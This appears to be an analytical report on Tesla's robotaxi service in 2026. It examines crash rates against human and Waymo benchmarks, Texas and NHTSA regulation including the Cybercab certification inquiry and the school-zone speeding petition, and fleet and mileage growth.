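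The other four Cybercabs had a steering wheel, a test driver and Tesla's driver assistance switched on. One hit a car at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia, according to the opening of an Electrek article reposted in AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026). Electrek concluded that speed is probably the biggest limitation of Tesla's self-driving programme.

These eight crashes are poor evidence for it, though it may be right. If Tesla reported the test-driver crashes under the level 2 rules, as the driver assistance suggests, it had to report only the severe ones, so a test driver who scraped a kerb at 3 mph wouldn't appear in the files. The driverless cars also mostly stay off highways, so they have had little opportunity to crash at 53 mph.

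### Crashes per mile

The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to Munchen. This fits the milestones Tesla has announced. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total was 380,000 miles on 22 July and had passed one million by 3 September. By 18 October it was 3.1 million.

Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is one per 83,000 miles. The count is small enough for chance to affect it, and a fleet that averages anywhere from 15 to 36 crashes over that distance could have had 24. The 95 percent range is therefore one crash per 56,000 to 130,000 miles.

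The table divides the driverless crashes into those before and after the end of August. Total mileage was about 930,000 at that point, assuming it grew at a steady percentage rate between Tesla's two summer figures. The first row uses Electrek's estimate of the miles driven with monitors.

| Period | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000–105,000 |
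| Driverless, to end of August | 18 | 930,000 | 52,000 | 33,000–87,000 |
| Driverless, September | 6 | 1,050,000 | 175,000 | 80,000–480,000 |
| All driverless, to end of September | 24 | 1,980,000 | 83,000 | 56,000–130,000 |

There is no sign here that the cars crashed more often after Tesla removed the monitors, but the mileage in the first row is uncertain. TechSpot used about 500,000 miles for the nine crashes up to November 2025, which gives one crash per 55,000 miles. Fortune (2026) reported about 700,000 paid miles by then, which would give one crash per 78,000 miles.

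Munchen writes that robotaxi crashes "surged" in August and September and rose faster than miles driven. Crashes did surge, but the claim that they outpaced mileage doesn't fit the driverless figures. The cars had nine crashes over roughly 465,000 miles in August, and nine over about the same distance from January to July. In September they drove more than twice as far as in August and had fewer crashes.

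A fall as large as September's would be unlikely by chance. Tesla was adding parts of version 15 to the robotaxis' software during this period, which may have helped, but easier routes or new cities may also have helped. One good month is limited evidence, and late reports could still raise September's number.

### Why one crash per 500,000 miles is the wrong yardstick

Human drivers in the United States have one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. News reports have often compared Tesla's figure with this one. From this comparison, the full title of EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts Tesla's crash rate at up to eight times the human rate.

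The comparison is unfair to Tesla because the human figure, unlike Tesla's, leaves out crashes that nobody reports to the police, such as reversing into a pole at 1 mph. NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone go unreported. If 60 percent of all crashes go unreported, the true number is 2.5 times the reported one, and the human figure becomes one crash per 200,000 miles. EVXL and TechSpot both mention this correction, which reduces the ratio of Tesla's crash rate to the human rate to about 3.5 for the crashes with monitors.

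A second correction, which gets less attention, is needed because the two rates count crashes differently. The national figure divides crashes by the miles that all vehicles drive, so a collision between two cars counts once even though it involves two drivers. Tesla's rate counts every crash involving one of its cars. If most crashes involve two vehicles, an average driver is in one every 100,000 to 200,000 miles. Tesla's figure of 83,000 miles per crash is not far below that range, and the top of Tesla's own range, 130,000, falls within it.

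Comparing the robotaxis only with human city driving would narrow the gap further, because the national average includes highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. However, robotaxis have the advantage that they can stay parked in an ice storm, when people often have to drive. These adjustments are too rough to show that Tesla's cars match human drivers on minor crashes, but they are enough to discredit the claim that the cars are eight times worse.

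The claim that the robotaxis are four times worse than human drivers relies on Tesla's figure for how often people have minor collisions, roughly one per 230,000 miles. Tesla says it estimated this rate by multiplying the national rate of crashes serious enough for a tow by the ratio of minor to major collisions among Teslas that people drive themselves. The estimate depends on the threshold Tesla's cars use to detect a minor collision, which may be quite different from NHTSA's.

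Tesla's crash rate for FSD can't be applied to minor collisions involving driverless robotaxis, such as scraping a pole. The company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with FSD engaged in the third quarter of 2025, according to EVXL. An owner was watching the road during those miles, and Tesla's method for comparing FSD with the national average focuses on major collisions.

### Comparison with Waymo

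Waymo reports its crashes under the same order, so its totals are the closest available comparison. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* gives 1,267 crashes and more than 125 million driverless miles for Waymo, or about one crash per 99,000 miles. That is well within Tesla's range. But many of Waymo's reports date from before June 2025, when the order had no $1,000 threshold, and some may involve cars with test drivers. Waymo's rate would be lower under the rules that apply to Tesla.

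The Austin figures favour Waymo more clearly. In February 2026, EVXL cited a Bloomberg count of about 50 Waymo incidents in the city. Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles there without a human driver by the end of 2025. If the count covers that whole period, the rate is about one incident per 214,000 miles; if it covers only part, the rate is higher. Tesla's cars probably crash more often than Waymo's, perhaps about twice as often, but the data don't rule out a much smaller gap.

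Even under identical reporting rules, a count of all crashes is a poor measure of safety. Waymo calculates that in 43 percent of its reported crashes in Austin, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. It recommends comparing crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, because police data cover those better and companies must report all of them.

Waymo publishes its rates of injury and airbag crashes beside a human benchmark. The benchmark uses police records from the same areas, excludes freeways and adds an allowance for injuries not reported to police. In Austin, the benchmark is 3.34 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 0.65. For crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, the benchmark is 2.37 and Waymo's rate is 0.37. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the list of reports it used, so outsiders can repeat the work. Tesla hasn't published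 anything comparable for its robotaxis.

Serious injuries are so rare that only Waymo has driven enough miles for a meaningful estimate of how often they occur. Over 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas, it had 92 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its benchmark. By September 2026, it was claiming 95 percent fewer, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

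The benchmark for those crashes is 0.22 per million miles. By the rule of three, Tesla would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. It announced 10 million miles in early December, though Kothari notes that the company didn't make clear whether this included miles with an employee on board. The total has grown no faster since October than in the weeks before, so it could well include only driverless miles.

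### "Zero notable incidents"

Compton reported that Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents" on the July earnings call. By then, the driverless cars had been in at least six crashes, or nine if all of July's crashes happened before the call. They had driven 380,000 miles, so that is one crash every 42,000 to 63,000 miles.

The claim can still be true if "notable" means serious. Tesla didn't define the word, and bumps at walking pace are arguably not notable. Elluswamy also said on that call that every reported crash involved another vehicle hitting a stationary Tesla. That is harder to defend, because the Houston crash doesn't fit the description and Tesla had to report it by mid-June. Elluswamy may have left it out because a person was driving, but he was describing the safety of the service, which includes the operator.

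Even if nobody was hurt over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one serious crash per 127,000 miles. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, human drivers would be in about 1.3 injury crashes over the same distance, with a 28 percent chance of none.

### Tesla's safety report

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report on 22 October 2026. According to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), the report covers 22 January to 18 October and records no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026) gives the distance driven as 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles). Tesla estimates from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments over the same distance. The DoNews article is labelled as machine-written, and it lists California among the places covered, which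 is probably a mistake because Tesla's cars there have human drivers.

Tesla's estimate that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles looks reasonable. That is 2.9 per million miles, slightly below Waymo's benchmark for Austin. If Tesla's cars had the same true rate, their chance of having no injury crashes over that distance would be about one in 8,000. If the reported count of zero injury crashes is correct, it is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. It isn't evidence that they are safer than Waymo's cars, because a fleet with Waymo's overall rate would have about two injury crashes in that distance and an 11 percent chance of none.

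According to Munchen, someone needed hospital treatment after a driverless crash in August or September. If he is right, Tesla's report is wrong or uses a narrow definition of injury.

Munchen may have counted a Cybercab test car as a driverless one, in which case Tesla's count of zero could still be correct. Loynds describes a 5 mph Cybercab crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and a hospital visit, without making clear whether the car had a test driver. AutoPro reports that nobody was hurt in the four driverless Cybercab crashes. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish article, also reports that both of the Cybercab's injury crashes happened in tests with a driver. The place, month and severity all fit this explanation. However, a crash with driver assistance engaged should be in NHTSA's level 2 file, separate from the robotaxi reports, so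 Munchen would have had to mix the two.

Tesla may instead be counting only some injuries. 新浪汽车 writes that the service "caused" none, which could exclude injuries from crashes in which another driver hit a robotaxi. DoNews writes that nobody was injured. Neither article gives Tesla's definition, and the method Tesla publishes for FSD (Supervised) doesn't mention robotaxis. NHTSA's order is broader than either reading because it also covers alleged injuries.

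It is less likely that Tesla learned of the hospital visit too late to include it. NHTSA's November release should contain reports companies filed up to about mid-October, a week before Tesla published its own. Sina Auto (新浪汽车) was still repeating the zero figure on 4 December.

The disagreement affects Tesla's credibility more than the injury rate. One injury crash in 2 million miles is a rate of 0.5 per million miles, close to Waymo's 0.65 in Austin and far below the 3.34 for human drivers. If Tesla's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of so few injury crashes by the end of September would have been about 1 percent.

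That result may look better than it is. Waymo's benchmark reflects the busy central areas where its cars drive most, while Tesla's cars may spend more time on quieter suburban streets. The human figures also include late-night driving, which the robotaxis had largely avoided. DoNews reported in October that Tesla had extended its hours to run from 6 a.m. to midnight. The injury count for the summer of 2026 may not be final, since Tesla once took months to add a hospital visit to a crash report.

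## Which rules apply in Texas and at the federal level

Tesla needed an authorisation from the state of Texas to carry passengers without a driver, and it obtained one ten days before it opened the whole Austin service area to driverless cars on 3 June. The authorisation doesn't limit where in Texas the cars can go or how many there can be, so Tesla needed no further approval for the opening. The city of Austin had no power to block it. The federal dispute over the Cybercab began three months after the opening and does not affect the Model Ys that Tesla was using in June.

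### What Texas asks of an operator

Texas has banned its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. The ban also covered state agencies until 2025, when the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* lifted it for them, provided they don't discriminate against automated vehicles. The bill kept the ban for cities. It passed the state Senate 30 to 1 and the House 96 to 42.

Under the new law, a company needs an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what the applicant has to state about each vehicle:

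- It can obey Texas traffic law.
- It has a recording device.
- Its automated driving system complies with federal law.
- It can come to a stable stop if the driving system fails.
- It has a Texas registration and title.
- It has liability insurance, or the company insures it.

The applicant must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan covers how to reach the company's support staff, how to tow the car and how to tell whether it is driving itself.

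The application relies on the company's own statements. The DMV checks that it is complete and then has to approve it. There is no driving test or fee, and the authorisation doesn't expire. The law defines an automated vehicle as one capable of level 4 or 5 automation, so Tesla has in effect told the state that its robotaxis are level 4, but the authorisation is not evidence that they are.

The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but state agencies first had to write detailed rules. The last of these rules took effect on 27 February 2026, and companies had 90 days to comply, until 28 May. Tesla's driverless rides between January and late May therefore needed no state authorisation.

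Tesla Robotaxi LLC had held its authorisation since 24 May, according to a DMV spokesperson cited in Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). The electric-vehicle site EVMagz reported that the authorisation appeared in the state's online records on 28 May. Both dates can be right if the state published the record only when the requirement began.

From 28 May, Tesla needed the authorisation both to keep its driverless cars in South Austin and to send them to Pflugerville, so the law doesn't explain very well why the expansion came a few days after the authorisation.

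Texas doesn't approve individual models either, so Tesla could add the Cybercab in September without asking the DMV or notifying it in advance. The state normally requires ride-hailing cars to have four doors, but the 2025 law exempts automated cars, including the two-door Cybercab.

The law deals less clearly with remote driving. It defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle, so a Tesla employee who steers a car from an office isn't one. It also waives the need for a licensed driver only while the automated system is engaged. Legislators don't seem to have considered what happens when a remote operator takes over.

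### When the state can stop the cars

Local police and the Department of Public Safety enforce traffic law against robotaxis as they do against other cars. Under the 2025 law, they issue the ticket to the company that holds the authorisation. A ticket doesn't threaten the service, because only the Texas DMV can suspend or restrict an authorisation. It can do so over dangerous driving only if a car has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The DMV's handout for police defines serious bodily injury as death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or the lasting loss of a bodily function.

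That threshold is high enough to exclude nearly everything that riders and reporters complained about. No publicly described crash of a Tesla robotaxi in Texas has clearly caused an injury that severe. The DMV could still act if it judged such an injury likely, for example if the cars repeatedly ran red lights.

The Texas DMV's suspension process is slow. The DMV has to notify the company and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem, and the law sets no maximum. If the company doesn't fix it, the DMV issues a decision. The company then has 10 days to request a review, and the DMV has another 10 to complete it. The cars can keep running during those 20 days. After a suspension, the company can ask for a hearing, and if the state doesn't hold one within about two months, the suspension ends automatically.

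The DMV can suspend a company's authorisation immediately if the company fails to update its paperwork. The process is slower if the company's cars are dangerous. That can be defended, since correcting the software makes every car in the fleet safer and a suspension alone doesn't. But it leaves the state with no quick way to take a whole fleet off the road after a serious accident.

On 2 June, the day before Tesla's announcement, the Texas DMV said that it had begun enforcing the law and that the public could now report dangerous automated vehicles online (*Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026).

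### What Austin can still do

The city mostly coordinates with the companies and prepares for emergencies. City officials told Axios that their working group on automated vehicles had been discussing the Cybercab with Tesla since October 2024, when the company unveiled it. Before the car entered service, Tesla gave the city's emergency crews written guides and trained them to deal with crashes. The guides and training are useful because an empty car has no driver whom firefighters can ask to move it.

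Austin also keeps a log of incidents, which by early September 2026 listed 10 incidents or complaints about Tesla's automated cars since June 2025. The city classed seven of them as safety concerns. People reported cars failing to yield at a crosswalk, running a flashing red light and driving the wrong way on a street that the city had temporarily made one-way. On 2 September, a pedestrian on South Congress Avenue reported that an empty robotaxi had come so close that they thought it would hit them.

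The log has only ten entries in 15 months and is far from complete, since Tesla had reported more than ten crashes to NHTSA by the end of March 2026. It is more useful for near misses and traffic violations, which companies don't have to report to NHTSA when nothing is damaged and nobody is hurt. The city can pass these reports on to Tesla or the state, and its police can write tickets, but it can't order Tesla to keep out of a neighbourhood or put monitors back in the cars.

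### The contrast with California

California requires permits rather than relying on a company's own statements. A company needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars without a driver and then to deploy them, and further permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers in them. Tesla did not have these permits when it expanded in Austin. Goren (2026), in an article for a law firm, wrote that California's regulators had made the door "very hard to walk through".

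Tesla offered driverless rides in Texas, which required a form, but kept a person at the wheel in California, which required permits. Permits may not be the only reason for the difference, since Tesla also moved slowly in Texas, where the law allowed it to move faster. But if Texas had used California's system, Tesla would have needed a regulator's approval before making its June announcement.

### Why federal standards don't catch the Model Y

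States regulate how people and companies use cars on the road, while the federal government regulates how manufacturers build them. NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards, but it does not approve models before they go on sale. Most other countries require that approval, as Reuters reporter Roy noted.

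Tesla's robotaxi Model Y has the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors that federal safety standards require. Removing the safety monitor doesn't change the car's equipment, so Tesla needed no new certification for the driverless rides in January or the expansion in June.

No federal standard measures how well a car's software drives. NHTSA is developing one through a project called ASCEND with an industry consortium linked to SAE, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026). NHTSA has tried out junction scenarios at its own site with several unnamed companies. Until that standard exists, NHTSA's main power over driverless Model Ys is to investigate suspected safety defects, including those in the software, and order recalls, which it can do only after the cars are on the road.

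### How Zoox got its exemption

A car without manual controls is harder to certify because some NHTSA standards are still written for human drivers. The brake standard reads, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." NHTSA did change its standards in 2022 to allow cars without steering wheels, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explained.

A manufacturer whose car doesn't comply can ask NHTSA for an exemption, for instance by showing that the car is at least as safe overall as a compliant car. Exemptions of this kind cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

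Zoox tried to avoid that limit by certifying in 2022 that its robotaxi, which has two benches facing each other and no driving controls, met federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry in March 2023. The following year, three NHTSA employees inspected and measured the vehicle at a Zoox site in Las Vegas. They found that it appeared to violate eight standards, as it had no brake pedal, rear-view mirrors, windscreen wipers or defoggers.

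Zoox applied for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles in June 2025, according to NHTSA's document closing the case. In July 2026, four years after its original certification, Zoox received a second exemption, which cleared the way for it to charge passengers.

Reports differ on how many vehicles the second exemption covers. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) gives the limit as 2,500 a year, and Roy gives the same figure for the exemption process in general. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) gives it as 2,500 over two years. The annual figure is more likely to be right because it is the usual legal limit. Either limit would be far below the millions of Cybercabs Musk wants to build.

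### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. Tesla had told the agency that the cars met all applicable standards. It had not applied for an exemption, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026). The inquiry is an *audit query*, in which NHTSA examines how a manufacturer reached its conclusion. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) singles out the extent to which Tesla had decided that some standards don't apply to the car.

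NHTSA estimated that the inquiry covered 1,000 Cybercabs. Tesla had added only 45 to its Texas authorisation by then, so the estimate must include many cars that were not yet carrying passengers.

A week later, on 10 September, NHTSA issued a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. An incomplete or untruthful answer could cost Tesla up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). NHTSA also reminded Tesla that a company may not certify a car if it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect, so Tesla has to defend its reasons for certifying the car as well as the car itself.

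Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that, in one of its requests, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. The agency had already written that the Cybercab lacks "permanently attached" controls, which suggests it suspected that Tesla had a removable set. Tesla has tested Cybercabs with a steering wheel and a driver. If it certified the car with controls fitted and then removed them, it might have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. This is only an inference from NHTSA's questions, and Tesla may have relied on a different argument.

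### Tesla's position and its critics

Tesla says the Cybercab complies with existing rules and therefore needs no exemption. It has not publicly explained how a car without a pedal meets a standard that requires a foot control. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that never has one. NHTSA seems to expect the same argument, since it asked Tesla to list the standards that Tesla thinks don't apply.

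This argument makes some sense. A brake pedal lets the driver stop the car, but the Cybercab's driver is a computer, which doesn't need one. A pedal might even make the car less safe if a passenger could press it by accident. Tesla also has reason to think the government is sympathetic. Moravy, its head of vehicle engineering, said on the July earnings call that Tesla had been open with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and that "we have a partner there". According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the fine print of the Zoox decision should make Tesla even more confident.

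Based on what is public, the critics have the stronger legal argument. Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Roy that he saw no reasonable reading of the standards under which the Cybercab complies. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA who now teaches law at UCLA, argued that the agency had made clear through the Zoox case that it expected companies to apply for exemptions. She found it "gobsmacking" that Tesla had ignored this, and took the inquiry as a sign that NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla". Her remarks, originally to Ars Technica, appear in Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026).

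NHTSA's proposed rule change also weakens Tesla's case. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported. NHTSA would have little reason to drop the requirement if it already didn't apply to these cars. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes rewrite a rule just to clarify it, but when NHTSA announced the inquiry, it said existing standards "remain in force" until the new ones are finished.

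A strong legal case may not be enough to stop the cars. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that Tesla could "flood the market" with Cybercabs while regulators spent years on the dispute. Former NHTSA officials told Roy that the dispute could end up in court, where the agency has not always won. Tesla may also be betting that Washington will change the rules first. That looks commercially reasonable, but a new rule wouldn't automatically excuse Cybercabs built before the change, because a car normally has to meet the standards in force when it was made.

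If NHTSA ruled against the Cybercab, Tesla's Texas authorisation could also be at risk, because it relies on Tesla's statement that the driving system complies with federal law, including the safety standards. Tesla might have to correct that statement within 30 days, and failing to do so is one of the few reasons the DMV can suspend an authorisation immediately. Tesla's lawyers could argue that the statement covers only the driving system, and that a missing pedal is a fault in the rest of the car.

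Tesla had until 30 September to answer the Special Order, but it asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla marked its whole response as confidential business information, so the public version contains a single sentence. Manufacturers may protect trade secrets, but it is hard to see why Tesla's reading of a published brake standard would qualify as one.

By 3 December there had been no further news of the inquiry, according to IT之家. NHTSA had neither accepted the certification nor found that the Cybercab violates a standard, and Tesla was still adding Cybercabs to its service. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, had recently told a workshop that the final rules for cars without manual controls would come soon. The agency had proposed changes to six standards by then, with more to follow. One proposal would allow turquoise lights on the outside of a car to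 show that it is driving itself.

### The school-zone petition

The second federal matter is about how the robotaxis drive, and it includes the Model Y. Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect. On 23 September 2026, the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. On 9 October, NHTSA opened a file, DP26010, to decide whether to investigate.

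The evidence so far is thin. The petitioner supplied links to three social media videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) counts four incidents, but three are the social media reports and the fourth is a complaint to the agency, probably the petition itself. NHTSA lists no crashes or injuries. Three videos can't show how often the cars speed, though each can show a single instance if the speed and the sign are both visible.

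The allegation is still plausible. Videos from the June 2025 launch showed robotaxis exceeding speed limits, and Tesla listed more natural speeds in school zones among the improvements in version 15. This suggests that Tesla wasn't satisfied with how earlier versions behaved there, though the cars could have been too slow rather than too fast.

If the robotaxis misread a flashing school sign, every car with the same software could make the same mistake each school day, which makes the fault more serious than one driver's bad habit. Police can ticket Tesla for a single violation, but only a software change would prevent the others. NHTSA can require that change through a recall. In late 2025, it opened an investigation into Waymo after reports that the company's cars had failed to stop for school buses.

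NHTSA estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles, all from the 2026 model year. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calls this the first federal figure he has seen for the size of the fleet, but suspects that it comes from Tesla's Texas registrations, which include cars not in use. Another reason to treat the figure as a rough guess is that NHTSA gave the same number in September for Cybercabs alone, and the petition also covers Model Ys.

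NHTSA has to open a file to consider a petition, and opening one is not a finding that the cars are defective or that the videos are genuine. Some headlines called the petition a probe, which makes it sound further along than it is. As of mid-October, NHTSA had not decided whether to grant it, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), and it appears not to have decided by early December. Federal rules give the agency 120 days from receiving a petition, so its answer is due by about 21 January 2027. If it grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could end in a recall.

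## How the fleet grew after June and how it compares with Waymo

Tesla's driverless cars covered their first 380,000 miles in the six months to 22 July 2026. By early December they were covering that distance in less than two days. The table shows the totals in between. Munchen gave the figure for the end of September, and the others come from Tesla. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported the September milestone, and DoNews reported the October one.

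| Date in 2026 | Total driverless miles | Average per week since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | 15,000 (since 22 January) |
| 3 September | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 30 September | 2 million | 260,000 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 430,000 |
| 2 December | 10 million | 1.1 million |

Most of the totals are round numbers that Tesla said it had passed, so the weekly averages are approximate. Between 30 September and 2 December the cars drove about 8 million miles, or 890,000 a week, and their weekly mileage was much higher by the end. 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), a Chinese report on the fleet passing 10 million miles, puts the latest pace at 230,400 miles a day, or 1.6 million a week, which it describes as almost three times the pace of six weeks earlier.

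Tesla described the 10 million miles as driverless, according to 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), and the weekly figures support that. The highest weekly total up to mid-October was 558,000 miles. If the weekly total then rose steadily to 1.6 million by early December, the cars added about 7 million miles to the 3.1 million they already had, so few of the 10 million could have been driven with a monitor. But all of these numbers probably come from Tesla, so this shows only that they are consistent with one another.

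### Model Ys first, then Cybercabs

Tesla had 59 automated vehicles registered in Texas on 9 June. By early September it had 420, including 45 Cybercabs, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, which cites Reuters. The other 375 were presumably Model Ys. Tesla had therefore expanded its Texas fleet more than sixfold with ordinary cars before the Cybercab carried its first passenger, and Model Ys drove nearly all of the first million miles.

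The Cybercab joined the Austin service on 3 September, almost two years after Tesla showed the prototype. TechRadar described the launch event as quiet and noted that Musk did not attend. The car seats only two people, so larger groups still need a Model Y. Kothari reported that Musk has since said Tesla will also build a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals.

The Cybercab has no manual controls or driver's seat. An employee could ride in one, but couldn't move to the driver's seat for freeway trips, as employees did when Tesla started in Austin. Tesla therefore had to be willing to run its software without a driver before it could use the car at all. The Model Ys in Austin had apparently been running without monitors for at least two weeks by the time the Cybercab arrived.

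Cybercab numbers then rose quickly, despite the federal inquiry into the car's certification. In October Tesla said it had more than 300 in service in Austin. By early December it had registered more than 1,000 in Texas, most of them for Austin and Dallas, according to 凤凰网. Registered cars may not be carrying passengers, so the two figures don't show that the working fleet tripled.

Kothari cites a Robotaxi Tracker count of more than 1,300 for Tesla's whole fleet, including its Model Ys. The count probably omits some cars that Tesla has registered but the tracker's volunteers haven't seen. Subtracting the 1,000 Cybercabs leaves about 300 Model Ys, and Tesla had more than that in Texas alone in September. A less likely explanation is that Tesla has retired some of its Model Ys.

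Mileage gives a rough idea of how many cars are in use. Waymo had about 300 cars in Austin in the spring, and they drove 406,000 miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in the week to 18 October, which would take about 330 cars at Waymo's rate. The 230,400 miles a day in December would take about 1,200 cars. So most of the 1,300 cars on the tracker's list could well be in regular use, unless each Tesla drives much farther per day than a Waymo.

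That probably wasn't true in September. The whole fleet averaged about 37,000 miles a day that month, which is less than 90 miles for each car registered in Texas, and the average is lower still if the Florida cars are included. Many of the registered cars must have been idle or working short hours. Part of the autumn's growth therefore came from using cars Tesla already had, and the longer operating hours introduced by October would have helped.

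### New cities and a larger Austin

Between July and December, the driverless service grew from six cities to eight, all in Texas and Florida. Tesla began carrying passengers in San Antonio on 9 November, less than two weeks after hinting that it would, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026).

Austin still accounted for most of Tesla's mileage after the service expanded to other cities. In the week to 18 October, Tesla drove 438,000 miles in Austin, 78 percent of its 558,000 nationwide, assuming both figures describe the same week. The other cities together accounted for about 120,000. Their share may have grown since, because Tesla now also runs Cybercabs in Dallas. Miami was due to get them on 10 December. Musk told shareholders that Las Vegas and Arizona would come next, according to 每日经济新闻.

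Tesla also enlarged the Austin service area twice in a month, from about 272 square miles earlier in the year to 443 in November and 689 in December. The first figure is only 11 percent above the 245 square miles that Electrek reported in March, so if the outer boundary did move in June, it didn't move far. 凤凰网 notes that enthusiasts have found that the app doesn't accept orders everywhere in the new area, so the real service area may be smaller than the December map shows.

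The number of cars has grown much faster than the service area. In June, Austin had about 14 driverless cars in 245 square miles, or one for every 17 or 18 square miles. The area had grown to 689 square miles by December. Even with only the 330 or so cars that were working in October, that would be about one car for every two square miles. If the same share of cars is idle as in June, the average drive to a pickup is now about a third as long.

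### The claim that Tesla had beaten Waymo in Austin

In late October, Jason Scharf posted a chart on X that showed Tesla's driverless mileage in Austin above Waymo's. He wrote that "the battle for Autonomous Austin might already be over." Musk replied, "It was never a real contest."

The chart came from Robotaxi Tracker, which uses mileage from the companies' own reports. It showed 438,000 miles for Tesla in the week to 18 October and 406,000 a week for Waymo. Both numbers are real, but they cover different periods, as Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Tesla reports its mileage every week, while Waymo publishes quarterly figures about three months after the quarter ends, so its 406,000 was a weekly average for April to June.

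Musk was therefore comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's figures for the spring, which had ended almost 16 weeks earlier. That is a long time in a business growing so fast that Tesla's Austin mileage had risen by 30 percent in the last week alone. Tesla's driverless cars averaged only about 15,000 miles a week across all cities in the first half of the year, so a comparison of the same months would have put Waymo far ahead.

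Waymo was probably still driving more miles than Tesla in Austin in mid-October, because it needed to have grown by only 8 percent since the spring. It drove 10.7 million miles in Austin up to the end of 2025, an average of about 250,000 a week, and its spring average was more than 60 percent higher. In California, where newer figures exist, Waymo drove 18 percent more miles from July to September than in the previous quarter. The same increase in Austin would have brought it to about 480,000 miles a week.

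Musk's claim was probably true by December, at least for miles. Even if Austin's share of Tesla's 1.6 million weekly miles had fallen to half, Tesla would be driving 800,000 miles a week there, and Waymo would have had to double its spring mileage to match that. Waymo's Austin figures for July to September are due around the end of December, and those for the last quarter of 2026 around the end of March.

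### The national gap

Across the United States, Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week from April to June, seven times as many as Tesla drove in its best week up to mid-October. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area each had more Waymo miles than Tesla had in total, according to Lambert. This comparison uses the same mismatched periods as Musk's, but here the mismatch favours Tesla.

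Tesla has since narrowed the gap, driving 1.6 million miles a week in December, about 40 percent of Waymo's spring figure. The best newer data on Waymo come from its quarterly filings with California's Public Utilities Commission, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone from July to September, or 2.5 million a week. That is over 50 percent more than Tesla's weekly mileage across all its locations in December.

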